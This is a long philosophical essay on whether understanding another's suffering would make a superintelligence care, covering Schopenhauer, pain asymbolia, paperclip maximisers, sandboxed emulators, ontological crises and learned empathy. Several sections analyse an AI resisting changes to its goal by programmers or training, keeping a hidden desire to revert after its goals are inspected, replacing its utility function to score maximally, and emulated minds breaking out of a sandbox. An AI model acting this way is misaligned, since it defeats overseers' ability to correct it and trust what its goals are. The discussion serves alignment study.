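Arthur Schopenhauer thought that being moved by another person's suffering takes more than imagining it. In *The Basis of Morality*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition in 1839, he asked how another's suffering can move someone to act as directly as his own does. He answered that the compassionate person must in some way identify with the sufferer, so that the barrier between them partly disappears. He denied that the onlooker mistakes the pain for one in his own body, so a colleague who pities a cook with a burned hand still knows that the hand is the cook's.

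Schopenhauer explained this with metaphysics. Following Kant, he held that space and time belong to the way things appear to us. He thought that things can be separate only if they differ in place or time, so he inferred that reality in itself is not divided into many beings. In his view, a compassionate person recognizes that the division between people is only an appearance, while an egoist takes it to be ultimately real. *Schopenhauer, Buddhism, and Compassion* compares his account with that of Shantideva, an eighth-century Buddhist monk, who argued that since there are no lasting selves to own suffering, people should prevent it simply because it is suffering.

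Welchman (2014) defends Schopenhauer's metaphysics but acknowledges that most commentators reject it. It also has an odd result for ethics, because if the cook and his colleague are really one being, her help begins to look like self-interest. According to Mannion's *Mitleid, Metaphysics and Morality* (*Mitleid* is German for compassion), Schopenhauer was mainly describing what moves compassionate people. Such a description can be accurate without implying that every sufficiently intelligent being would be compassionate.

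Pearce's claim that self-centredness is an illusion is more modest, since it doesn't require everyone to be one being. A superintelligence would presumably know that it isn't the centre of the world, and might also believe that a person is a body and a connected series of experiences, with no further self that has them.

It is hard to get from rejecting a deep self to impartial concern. Suppose a father favours one girl over all others because he believes she is his biological daughter, then learns that the hospital mixed up two babies. He has lost one reason for favouring her, but he may have others, such as their years together, and he may love her without needing a reason. He doesn't have to start loving every child equally. Similarly, someone who stops believing in a deep self can no longer think his pain matters more because it belongs to that self, but he still has his memories, his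 plans and his dislike of toothache. Parfit, who rejected the deep self, thought one could defensibly either conclude or deny that people have no special reason to care about their own futures.

Hare's exchange with Zeno Vendler shows how someone can hold one of the two beliefs without the other. Vendler held that "I" is an empty frame that any set of experiences could fill. On this view, imagining being the cook means viewing the actual situation from his side, so there is no gap between the imagined case and the actual one. Rabinowicz replies that this removes one gap but creates another, because people seem to care about themselves as particular persons, and that concern may not extend to whoever fills an empty frame. Hare himself rejected the idea of a self separate from body and experience, yet he told Vendler that he cared whether "this I" suffered and might not care about "that I".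 Rønnow-Rasmussen reasonably asks what the rational basis for this difference could be, but the lack of a basis for caring about one person more wouldn't provide a basis for caring about both.

Shantideva's argument has a similar limitation. If nobody owns any pain, then perhaps all pains matter equally, but they would also matter equally if none of them mattered. An impartial mind still needs some reason to oppose pain. A paperclip maximiser is also not selfish, so an argument against selfishness would not change its goal.

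Pearce would answer that agony is itself a reason to end it. If so, a mind that felt everyone's agony and favoured nobody would try to end all of it.

### Pain without distress

Between 1928 and 1930, the physician Paul Schilder documented eleven patients with a condition now known as pain asymbolia, according to *Pain asymbolia*, a German review. These patients, who have brain damage, say they feel pain but seem not to mind it. Schilder and Erwin Stengel described one woman who could tell sharp objects from blunt ones all over her body, but who reacted weakly or not at all when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. *Pain suffering and the self* reproduces their report that she never pulled her arm back forcefully, turned away or tried to avoid the investigator.

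*Asymbolia for pain* (Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramon Leiguarda, 1988) describes six more patients, five with strokes and one with a traumatic bleed. None had lost basic sensation. They did not withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional responses were absent or inadequate. They did not react normally to threatening gestures, and five of them ignored spoken threats. They seemed unconcerned about these deficits and unable to learn to protect themselves.

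The philosopher Nikola Grahek took such cases to show that ordinary pain has parts, including a sensation with a location, quality and intensity, and an unpleasantness that brings the urge to make it stop. Asymbolic patients have the sensation without the unpleasantness. On this reading, the motive is separate from the sensation, and a person can lose it and still feel something sharp going into their left hand.

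Colin Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues against Grahek that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity, rather than a component of pain. Klein thinks that pain motivates by its nature, roughly as an order to protect some part of the body. The patients still get the order but no longer care about what they are ordered to protect. This explains their indifference to threats better than Grahek's theory does. A raised fist causes no pain until it lands, so a missing component of pain can't by itself explain why a patient doesn't flinch at it.

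David Bain combines the two accounts. He agrees with Klein that the patients cannot care about their bodies, but thinks this changes the pain itself. In his view, a pain is unpleasant because it presents the state of your body as bad for you. Someone who no longer cares about her body does not experience damage to it as bad for her, so her pains are not unpleasant. Bain can explain both why the patients ignore threats and why they don't seem to be putting up with something awful. On Klein's account, it is less clear why a patient who receives the full order to protect her hand isn't at least bothered by it.

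The evidence from asymbolia cannot settle whether a feeling of pain carries its own motive. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases of the condition. Many theories attribute it to insula damage, but Berthier's team tested their patients soon after the brain injury, and the damage often spread beyond the insula. According to *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, nobody had since replicated the finding of asymbolia after insula damage. That paper's patient had lost much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions involved in emotion, but was still emotionally aware of pain. Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind doubt that asymbolic patients feel pain in the ordinary sense without its unpleasantness. Alexandre Duval and Colin Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*,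 find Griffith and Kind's reasons relatively weak.

Pearce could accept all these cases, because he was writing about agony, and a patient who doesn't mind a pinprick is not in agony. Hare's argument also began with suffering, a word people don't usually use for a sensation that nobody minds. If agony includes minding it, then agony motivates whoever has it, at least to some degree. But it is then harder to argue that representing pain leads to agony. An AI could represent the position, quality and intensity of the cook's burn, and perhaps even have a sensation like his, without minding it and so without being in agony.

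### What a model would have to contain

If Grahek is right, a model of the cook's pain would carry a motive only if it reproduced the unpleasantness as well as the sensation. On Bain's theory, the unpleasantness depends on the cook's caring about his body, so the model would have to include that care too. On Klein's theory, the pain may motivate by its nature, but it will not move anyone to act without the same care for the body. Copying the pain of the burn into a mind that has never cared about having a hand might then produce a state closer to that of Schilder's patient than to the cook's.

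An engineer could have the AI model the cook so completely that the modelled cook felt a terrible pain and wanted it to stop. Even then, the modelled cook, not the AI, would want relief, and he would want it for his own hand. He would have no particular wish to help the real cook at the stove, whom he might not know existed.

The pain might instead be the AI's own. Like the colleague with a twinge in her palm, it could get relief either by running the tap or by turning its attention away from the cook. It would prefer the tap when turning away was easier only if it cared about the cook's hand as he does. None of the three theories includes the claim that feeling his pain would make it care in that way.

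## How a model of a mind can be kept apart from the goal

A paperclip maximiser could represent the cook's pain in great detail without acting on it, because one part of the system predicts what will happen and another part scores the result.

### Prediction and scoring

The agent considers each action open to it. Its world model, the part that represents how things are and predicts what will follow from an action, gives the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The agent counts the paperclips in each outcome, multiplies each count by that outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that maximises

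Σ P(*o* | *a*) × C(*o*)

where the sum covers every possible outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent does *a*, and C(*o*) is the number of paperclips in *o*. Other agents can follow the same rule with a different utility function, which is any rule that gives each outcome a score, in place of C.

The cook's pain can affect this calculation only through P. If a burned hand would make him drop a crate of wire, the agent expects fewer paperclips from any plan that burns him. But C counts only paperclips, so two outcomes with the same number of them get the same score, even if the cook is comfortable in one and in agony in the other. This is true even if the agent's description of his agony is perfect.

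Suppose plan A would yield 1,000,000 paperclips and hurt 1,000 people, while plan B would yield 999,000 and hurt nobody. An agent whose only goal is to maximize paperclips chooses A. Now suppose it gains a much better model of the 1,000 people, so that it knows how each injury will feel and what each victim will say about it. If its forecast was already accurate, it included the effects of anything the victims would do to production, such as smashing machines, so the totals stay the same and the agent still chooses A.

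A better model could change the agent's choice by correcting its forecast. If the agent had overlooked some sabotage and A would yield only 998,000, it would switch to B. But it would switch just as readily to a plan that hurt the same people, locked them out of the factory and yielded 999,500.

The agent will choose plan B because of the suffering itself only if the scoring changes. Suppose the designer subtracts λ paperclips for each person hurt. Plan A then scores 1,000,000 − 1,000λ and plan B still scores 999,000, so B wins only if λ is greater than 1. The agent cannot derive λ from any information about the victims. It may know exactly whether a plan hurts 1,000 people or 900, but the difference affects the plan's score only if λ is above zero.

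In Yudkowsky's account, the agent never considers which outcomes are better or more justified. If it takes someone apart for his atoms, that doesn't mean it has a low opinion of him. It isn't disagreeing with him about the value of his life, so an argument that his life is valuable would have no bearing on its decision.

Researchers have written exact formulas for agents of this kind, and Yudkowsky points out that all of them leave the choice of utility function open. The simplest formulas require more computing power than the agent's whole environment contains. Even the designs of early 2017 for agents that can reason about changing themselves, which needed less computing power, were far too slow to run on anything realistic. Someone could still argue that every real superintelligence must care about suffering because the shortcuts needed to make such an agent practical work only for kind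 goals. The formulas alone can't rule this out, though Yudkowsky sees no sign of it.

### A quarantined emulator

In the 2013 thread, the commenter shminux recommended this separation as good engineering. He accepted that a perfect model of another being might affect the modeller's goals, but called that "more of bug than a feature". In a paperclip maximiser, he would separate the parts that model the environment, including humans, from the "core engine" that contains the goal. The AI could then run a sandboxed human emulator, a working imitation of a human mind.

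Suppose an AI is predicting how long a cook will keep working if the kitchen gets hotter. It puts an emulated cook in an emulated kitchen and turns up the heat. He swears, begs for water and walks out after forty minutes. The AI uses the forty minutes in its forecast and plans a shorter shift. It records the begging only as something the cook does at that temperature. Security researchers similarly run a virus on an isolated computer to see which files it deletes.

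Shminux thought anyone who wanted an AI's goal to last should prefer this design, and gave psychopaths as an example of people who sandbox their models of others. He expected Pearce to object that a sandboxed model isn't truly a first-person perspective. He was willing to concede this because he thought a superintelligence would probably sandbox its models anyway. He also accepted that an AI might change its goal after closely examining a suffering emulation, but saw no reason why it would have to.

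Some people want to make AI safer by separating prediction from action. *AI and World Models* (2026) describes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world without acting on it. When another AI recommended an action, the Scientist AI could estimate the consequences and help to prevent the action if it was harmful. Its world model might cover people's minds. Its predictions of pain would then protect people, as long as whoever decided which actions to block cared about pain.

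A quarantine can also fail. The AI has to use the emulator's output, so an emulated cook who realised what he was could mislead the AI about what the real cook would do. *The Obliqueness Thesis*, an essay on LessWrong, mentions several similar failures, including one in which simulated agents discover the real world and try to break out. An emulated cook who took control of the AI might use it kindly or want revenge. Either way, the AI would be pursuing his goals because he had seized it, not because understanding him had made it care about him.

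### Suffering inside the system

If the emulation is detailed enough, the emulated cook may really be in pain. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates* compares modeling a person with predicting the motion of the planets. Early astronomers used cycles and epicycles that didn't much resemble the solar system. Later ones calculated the motion of simplified planets moment by moment, so accurately that they could infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the path of Uranus. The most accurate model of a person might similarly follow a simplified mind from moment to moment. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reasons as the person. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trying to model a human as accurately as possible would probably create a person this way, though not necessarily the same person.

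Part of the paperclip maximiser would then be in agony, but when the emulated cook reaches for a tap, only his emulated hand moves. His agony could change the AI's plan only if it could affect the scoring or the AI's own machinery, and the sandbox is designed to prevent that.

Kawoomba argued in the thread that the pain would still belong to the whole maximiser, since people say that a person is in pain even though only part of the brain produces it. That may be a reasonable way to talk, but it doesn't help to predict what the maximiser will do. In a human, the parts that produce pain are connected to attention, memory and the muscles. Kawoomba himself accepted that the emulated feelings would not directly guide the larger system's actions.

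The suffering would still matter morally. *Mindcrime*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI, credits Bostrom with suggesting the term "mind crime" for cases in which an AI's own thinking does moral harm, such as when conscious beings suffer inside it. A separate Arbital introduction describes an AI modelling a man named Fred. If Fred might be unhappy, the AI could run thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him, and each version might suffer. The AI would stop running a version when new evidence counted against it, which the introduction compares to murder.

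Detailed modelling could therefore add to the suffering in the world. Suppose that, before choosing between plans A and B, the maximiser emulates 10,000 slightly different versions of each of the 1,000 potential victims. It might create ten million suffering minds just to predict plan A's effects, even if it then chose plan B. None of this suffering would lower either plan's score.

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it. The test must return 1 for every model that is a person, and may return 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the model is not a person, so the AI would run only models that scored 0. This could rule out many harmless models, since a model that is not a person can also score 1.

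Yudkowsky had no such test, apart from trivial ones, and he doubted two ways of avoiding the problem. One is to have the AI reason about averages and probabilities instead of a specific person. He replied that nobody knows whether this would prevent consciousness, because the quantities a programmer labels "abstract" still interact inside the computer. The other is to let a well-meaning AI work out the test for itself, but to do that safely, the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious.

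A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to use the test unless it led to more paperclips. Designers would themselves have to care about emulated people, and act before they knew for certain whether such people could suffer. *The Interests of Digital Minds* compares ignoring this uncertainty to fumigating a sealed building after hearing what might be someone knocking inside.

### When the world model changes

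To score an outcome, the maximiser has to find the paperclips in its world model. This is simple if a programmer wrote the model and labelled the paperclips in it. But if the AI learns its own model, the designer has to define the goal in terms of a model that doesn't exist yet. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) acknowledges this difficulty. The designer might describe a paperclip in advance and have the AI look for matching objects, but the AI might later adopt a different model in which nothing clearly matches.

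de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model uses to describe the world. In one of his examples, an agent has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. Before it can plan again, it has to work out what its old goal means in the new model.

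De Blanc proposed translating each state in the new model into a state in the old one, or into probabilities over several old states. The agent can then score a new state by looking up the old score. To find the translation, he searched for two mappings, one in each direction, that would make the models match as closely as possible on what each action would lead to and what the agent would observe.

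De Blanc tried this method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, de Blanc's program matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old inner squares. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc presented the method only as a starting point, because it was ad hoc and would take too much computation for large models.

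Pearce thought a discovery about the world could make a machine care. He told Yudkowsky that an unfeeling machine that came across consciousness would have made a "momentous ontological discovery", and asked how its goal could stay the same. The corridor example suggests an answer. When the agent finds a fifth square, it has to decide which square now counts as the right-hand end. If the agent learned that someone in the next room was in agony, it would have more to represent, but the right-hand end would stay where it was. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could learn what agony is like and still be just as sure what a paperclip is.

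Other discoveries could leave a goal with nothing to refer to. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. If the AI concluded that souls don't exist, it could not pursue that goal as stated. The paper warns that a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life might also turn out to be undefined.

The concept of a paperclip would probably survive a change in an agent's ontology better than the concept of a soul, but *The Obliqueness Thesis* suggests that paperclips too would become an increasingly unnatural category for a mind much more intelligent than humans. It also suggests that old values would be hard to translate into a new ontology. Translation would be straightforward if the new theory only added detail to the old one, but new theories in physics have generally done more than that. Some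 distortion of the values may be unavoidable, and the agent would need a reason to prefer one distortion to another.

An ontological crisis could therefore change what a superintelligence pursues, but there is no particular reason to expect the change to benefit the cook. A maximiser looking for the nearest equivalent of a paperclip would more likely choose some other arrangement of matter than the relief of pain. The problem may be worse for an AI designed to reduce suffering, because people know much less about what suffering is than about what a paperclip is. If nothing in the AI's new theory of the mind clearly corresponded to suffering, it might translate its goal into something its designers would not recognise.

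### Systems without a clean division

The paperclip formula has separate terms for prediction and scoring because someone wrote it that way. Engineers train most current AI systems instead of writing out their decision rules, and a trained system may have no such division. One method trains a neural network to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. If the trainers penalise actions that hurt people, the network learns to give those actions low estimates. Each estimate combines what the action is likely to cause with how much the trainers rewarded such results. The network may have no separate part that corresponds to λ.

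An observer may also be unable to distinguish the two by behaviour. Suppose one agent puts no value on people, but expects to lose two paperclips to sabotage for each person it hurts. Another expects no sabotage, but subtracts two paperclips from a plan's score for each person hurt. Both value plan A at 998,000 and choose B. They would behave differently if someone convinced them both that sabotage was impossible, but their choice of B doesn't show which agent cares. *The Obliqueness Thesis* notes more generally that one could describe all agents as having the same utility function and different beliefs about how to satisfy it.

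Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that knowledge and values aren't separate in language models, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. A language model generates text by choosing plausible continuations based on patterns in human writing. Because most authors write things their readers find morally acceptable, the model learns to produce acceptable continuations too. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it is far more likely to continue with "evil" than with "OK". Heylighen thinks that a language model asked to design a system to maximise paperclip production would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, except perhaps because Bostrom's thought experiment was in its training data.

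He is right that a model trained on human writing learns facts and values together. But human writing also includes crime novels and the memoirs of cruel men, and after a page in a murderer's voice, the most plausible next line may be cruel. A model that can continue both a sermon and a murderer's confession has predictive understanding of kindness and cruelty. Its training may also make it favour kindness, but the ability to predict what kind people would write isn't enough to show that it does.

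Heylighen also argues that no agent could choose all its actions by a single utility function. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers, and no computer could score them all. So a practical mind has to ignore nearly all its options. He thinks people and language models do this with many partly conflicting values, which direct them to what is relevant.

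The huge number of options doesn't by itself rule out a single goal. Chess programs can't examine every possible game, but they pursue checkmate by using estimates to decide which moves to explore. A paperclip maximiser could learn from humans where to look for good plans and then choose among them by counting paperclips. Heylighen would reply that chess is a narrow problem and that its shortcuts don't carry over to the real world. If he is right, an AI might have to absorb some human values to become generally capable. It might also be inefficient for an AI to keep separate concepts for its own states and other people's. Both possibilities give more support to the claim that the AIs people actually build will probably come to care about others' suffering than to the claim that every possible superintelligence must.

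People who reject a clean division between intelligence and goals don't necessarily expect a superintelligence to be kind. *The Obliqueness Thesis* denies that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent, and says its view doesn't imply that superintelligences would be morally good. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition would favour agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. It predicts that if goals converge on anything, they will converge on improving intelligence itself, "neither human morality nor paperclips".

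### Whether an agent would change its own goal

Humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, and they sometimes give up a goal as a result. Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* discusses Müller and Cannon's argument that a superintelligence could perhaps do the same and abandon its goal of making paperclips.

A superintelligence could ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, but it would need some standard for answering. Petersen (2020) observes in *Machines learning values* that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. A person who gives up a career to look after a sick parent, for example, already cares about the parent. If a paperclip maximiser's only standard is the number of paperclips, it will approve of its goal.

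Yudkowsky illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and can see what he would do after taking it. Suppose someone offers the maximiser an upgrade that sets λ at 2. It predicts that it would then choose plan B and make 999,000 paperclips, instead of the 1,000,000 it will make if it stays as it is. It turns down the upgrade for the same reason that it prefers A to B.

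In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically which designs would behave like this. An agent they call "realistic" predicts how a change to itself would affect its later actions, and judges the results by its current utility function. They proved that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every change it chooses will keep it acting optimally by its original goal. So it may rewrite itself to run faster, but it won't install a goal that leads to fewer paperclips.

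A "hedonistic" agent instead judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI meant to win at chess that finds a bug letting it replace its utility function. It chooses a function that always returns the maximum score, so it no longer needs to play well. A hedonistic paperclip maximiser could abandon its paperclip goal in the same way, but this would not help the cook, because the new function would also give his agony the maximum score.

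The third type is an "ignorant" agent, which doesn't consider that changing itself will change what it does later. It is indifferent between keeping its goal and replacing it, so it might acquire concern for others by accident, but it might just as easily acquire a worse goal or damage its own circuits.

The proof about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself would do. It also covers only changes the agent makes, so it doesn't rule out programmers or a training process changing the goal. A realistic agent would resist such changes if it could. This resistance would be useful if its designers had given it the right goal and dangerous if they had made a mistake.

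An AI could start resisting changes to its goal too early, while it is still learning what to value. If each lesson replaced its utility function, a realistic agent would prefer to stop the lessons and keep the function it had. Designers might avoid this by giving it a fixed goal of satisfying people's values and letting it learn what those values are. Further lessons would then help it achieve that goal. A detailed model of the cook's pain would also affect its choices, because the goal would refer to what he wants.

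Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. One is that it already has a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. Another is that others can inspect its goals and will cooperate only if they approve. A paperclip maximiser might do best by making itself care about people if they offered it two million paperclips on the condition that they could verify it really cared. A participant in the 2013 thread added that it might also leave itself a hidden desire to change back later.

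An agent might also drop part of its goal to save storage if that part was very unlikely to affect any decision. This could remove concern for suffering as well as create it. For example, an AI that cared about suffering might delete that concern if it was almost certain it would never meet another being that could suffer.

An AI can make any of these choices only if it can already foresee what a change to its goal would do. Early in training, it may have neither that ability nor a settled goal to protect. If learning to predict people also shapes what it wants at that stage, it could come to care about them before it had any reason to resist that change.

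## Whether using one's own circuits to model others produces care

One argument for the likelihood claim is that the most efficient way to model another mind is to reuse the model of one's own, and that this reuse produces care.

Ilya Sutskever made a version of this argument in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recommended that AI companies aim for an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought such an AI might be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because it would be sentient itself. He cited people's empathy for animals and mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same. He thought empathy emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he called the most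 efficient way to do it.

Sutskever didn't explain how a shared circuit would produce a motive. Later in the interview he called it mysterious that evolution had made people care about their standing with others. The genome could easily connect a smell sensor to the neurons that release dopamine, but no sensor detects social standing, which the brain has to work out from many clues. He had considered whether evolution might have marked out a place in the brain whose activity people would care about, but rejected the idea because children who lose half their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half. Another person's pain raises the same puzzle, since no sensor detects it. A shared circuit would solve this elegantly, because evolution would only have to make people dislike their own pain, and the circuit would extend the dislike to everyone else's.

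### Why humans might work this way and an AI might not

Yudkowsky had given a similar account of human sympathy in *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), but he drew the opposite conclusion about AI. He argued that a brain is too complicated to work out from scratch, as people did with gravity, but that each person already has a brain very like the ones they want to predict. They can put their own brain into a state like the other person's and use what it does as a forecast. Yudkowsky calls this empathy. He uses "sympathy" to mean hurting when someone else hurts, which changes what people learn to do as well as what they expect.

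Yudkowsky suggested that sympathy began with relatives. A mother who winces when her child winces will help with hunger, cold and thorns without needing a separate urge for each. Sympathy took little further evolution because the brain could already mirror other people's feelings, whereas a general desire for relatives to get what they want would have required a built-in definition of "wanting". Sympathy also helped people keep allies, since someone who winces when friends wince will try not to upset them. He thought, without being sure, that human sympathy is on by default and that people switch it off for enemies.

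On this account, care required humans to predict one another by reusing their own brains, and evolution to attach a motive to the result because the motive helped them reproduce. An AI might develop without either step. A computer can quickly move resources from one program to another, whereas a brain can't quickly switch its visual areas to hearing in the dark. Yudkowsky therefore saw no reason for an AI to force its own mind into another person's state. It could run a separate model, perhaps with quite different algorithms, and avoid the "risk and mess" of mixing that person's states with its own. A paperclip maximiser that still needed human help could work out which actions would make people like it, as someone might learn which levers to pull on a complicated machine.

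This argument is convincing for an AI that chooses how to model people, or whose designers choose for it. But engineers train most current AIs without deciding how they represent people, and a network with limited capacity may well use some of the same parts to model itself and others. Sutskever could be right about what efficient training produces even though a superintelligence would have other options. If so, the second part of Yudkowsky's account matters more, because the evolutionary pressures that attached a motive to the shared machinery don't apply to a neural network.

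As Gordon Worley objected, Pearce's argument also depends on the superintelligence reusing its own circuits to model people, because one that used separate circuits would not feel their pain. Pearce can define full-spectrum superintelligence to include this reuse, but then he needs a separate argument that anyone will build one.

*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?*, an essay on LessWrong, reverses the usual order. It suggests that early humans first evolved circuits for predicting other apes, because a great deal depended on whether a neighbour would share food, and later used those circuits to predict themselves. The brain would then store predictions of a neighbour's happiness in the same place in memory as predictions of its own. The essay also proposes that brains tend to produce the feelings they predict for themselves. Someone who foresees a neighbour's happiness therefore becomes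 happy too, unless the brain flags the prediction as somebody else's.

The flag weakens any argument from this theory to AI. A programmer could add one with a single extra variable, and a learning system would have a reason to develop one if confusing itself with others caused mistakes. The essay considers an idealised learner made up of many competing predictors, some good at predicting apes and others at predicting the learner itself, and concludes that this learner would not obviously develop empathy by default.

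### How a reward model could spill over

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) described how using the same circuits to model oneself and others might produce a motive to care, even if nobody designed it in. He thinks that mammals and birds work this way, and that future AIs might too.

Suppose a kitchen robot gets a reward of −10 whenever its gripper overheats, and 0 otherwise. In this example, the robot's "pain" means overheating, whether or not the robot feels anything. The reward has no term for the cook.

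The robot first learns a world model by predicting what its sensors will detect. The model compresses each situation into a code, a long list of numbers. The robot receives rewards only for situations it has been in, but to plan, it must also judge how good or bad imagined situations are. So it trains a reward model, which estimates the reward for a situation from its code.

A good world model can apply much of what it learns about burns both to itself and to others. Hot metal damages whatever touches it, and cold water helps, whether a cook or a robot is holding the pan. Millidge compares this with recognising an object wherever it appears in view. A model that kept entirely separate concepts for itself and others would need at least twice the storage and data. So a good model's representations of "I am in pain" and "the cook is in pain" will probably have a lot in common.

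The spillover happens when the reward model scores these codes. It has learned that codes of a certain kind go with a reward of −10, and it gives similar scores to similar codes, so it returns a negative number when the robot imagines the cook burning his hand. The robot then prefers plans in which the cook doesn't get burned, even though its reward is completely selfish.

This would explain why people usually empathise more with those who resemble them, since greater similarity would bring the codes closer together. Millidge suggests that empathy might also increase as models grow larger and more powerful, though he notes that larger models might draw finer distinctions. An AI trained on human writing could represent human experience in great detail, which might bring its codes for people closer to its codes for itself. But a program running across a data centre has no human body, and one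 commenter on Millidge's essay worried that without a shared physiology an AI would have good reason to model humans and itself with separate circuits.

Millidge exempts AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans perfectly, from this argument. AIXI can look up the exact value of any situation it imagines, so it doesn't need to estimate values from experience. It would understand people very well but feel nothing for them. A paperclip maximiser that counts paperclips with an exact formula is exempt for the same reason. Millidge's argument therefore can't show that a superintelligence would have to care about suffering, but it could apply to any AI that has to learn what is good or bad from limited experience.

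Whether the spillover amounts to concern depends on what the robot does with the score. If it scores the outcomes of its plans, a plan in which it leaves the kitchen while the cook burns his hand still scores badly, so it has a reason to help him. If it scores only what it is currently representing, it can improve the score by thinking about something else. It may also not use the score at all, since, as another commenter pointed out, a prediction of reward can be just another of an agent's beliefs about the world, with no more influence on its decisions than a guess about whether a number will be odd or even.

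The AI might also pick up the wrong preference. A commenter observed that if an AI picks up Millidge's liking for chocolate, it will probably want chocolate for itself, not for Millidge. If chocolate is scarce, sharing his tastes would bring the AI into conflict with him.

### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches AI safety, raised a more basic objection in the comments. Suppose a creature gets a reward only when it eats chocolate. Its reward model might at first predict a reward when it sees someone else eating chocolate. But the creature gets no reward, so learning corrects the prediction. After enough corrections, the creature should stop caring whether anyone else eats chocolate.

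Byrnes developed the objection in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu may look forward to her first piece of feta. But her feelings about tofu stop affecting how she feels about feta once she takes a bite, and perhaps as soon as someone tells her that feta is a different food. Adults have separate opinions of the two. Byrnes argues that eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are also very different situations, because only the first involves chewing, tasting the tofu and feeling full.

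The argument applies to both parts of Millidge's mechanism. To predict what will happen next, the world model has to represent an event happening to oneself differently enough from the same event happening to someone else to tell them apart. The reward model can then use that difference, because only the first brings a reward. Byrnes accepts that a baby who loves hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but he doesn't expect the effect to last even five minutes.

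He distinguishes overlap in meaning from overlap in motive. The thought of Ahmed being happy still has much in common with the thought of being happy oneself, because both involve the concept of happiness and its associations. Learning preserves this overlap because it helps with prediction, but removes the overlap in motive because it makes predictions worse. If he is right, the efficiency that Sutskever points to explains why people and AIs would use the same concepts for themselves and others, but not why they would care about others.

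Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, had expected a different argument for empathy. People are the most important part of one another's surroundings and are hard to predict, but everyone has a brain that is extremely good at simulating a human. Using one's own brain to simulate other people's thoughts therefore saves effort. Kulveit argued that doing so activates some of the machinery that senses one's own body and pursues one's own goals, and so produces similar feelings.

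Byrnes accepts that people simulate one another in this way by default, but he denies that the simulation brings kind motives with it. Someone working out how to pick up feta might think of how she picks up tofu, but a taste for tofu won't make her like feta. A participant replied that if picking up tofu feels satisfying, picking up feta should seem satisfying too. Byrnes agreed about that case, because the reason for the satisfaction applies to both foods. But people dislike being punched because it hurts, and they don't feel that pain when somebody else is punched. An unsympathetic onlooker might be reminded of his own pain for a moment, then notice that he was in no danger and carry on unconcerned.

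Kulveit's argument does differ from the tofu case in one respect. If simulating a burn is itself unpleasant, the onlooker gets a small punishment each time, and accurate learning won't remove it. But he may learn to avoid simulating people in pain rather than to help them. One commenter noted that he loses very little by doing this if the other person has no power over him. Someone who has to keep simulating others may not share their feelings either. A game player in the same discussion described pulling off a surprise comeback, vividly imagining his opponent's dismay and chuckling about it. His amusement was a reaction to the simulated person, and he doubted that a more accurate simulation would change it.

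### A worked example

A small numerical example shows how spillover can arise and then disappear. The kitchen has four possible situations: the robot is in pain, the robot is comfortable, the cook is in pain, and the cook is comfortable. The robot's reward is −10 when it is in pain and 0 in the other three situations. Suppose all four occur equally often and the robot has to find a rule that predicts the reward.

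First give it a simple learner, which can add one amount for pain, another for the situation's being about the robot itself, and a constant. The learner chooses the amounts that make the sum of its squared errors as small as possible. The best rule it can find is

score = 2.5 − 5 × pain − 5 × self

where "pain" is 1 if someone is in pain and 0 otherwise, and "self" is 1 if that someone is the robot. For the cook's pain, this gives 2.5 − 5 = −2.5.

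A second learner can also use a term for the combination of pain and self. It finds the rule

score = −10 × pain × self

which is right every time and gives the cook's pain a score of 0.

| Situation | Actual reward | Learner that only adds | Learner that can combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in pain | −10 | −7.5 | −10 |
| Robot comfortable | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Cook in pain | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Cook comfortable | 0 | +2.5 | 0 |

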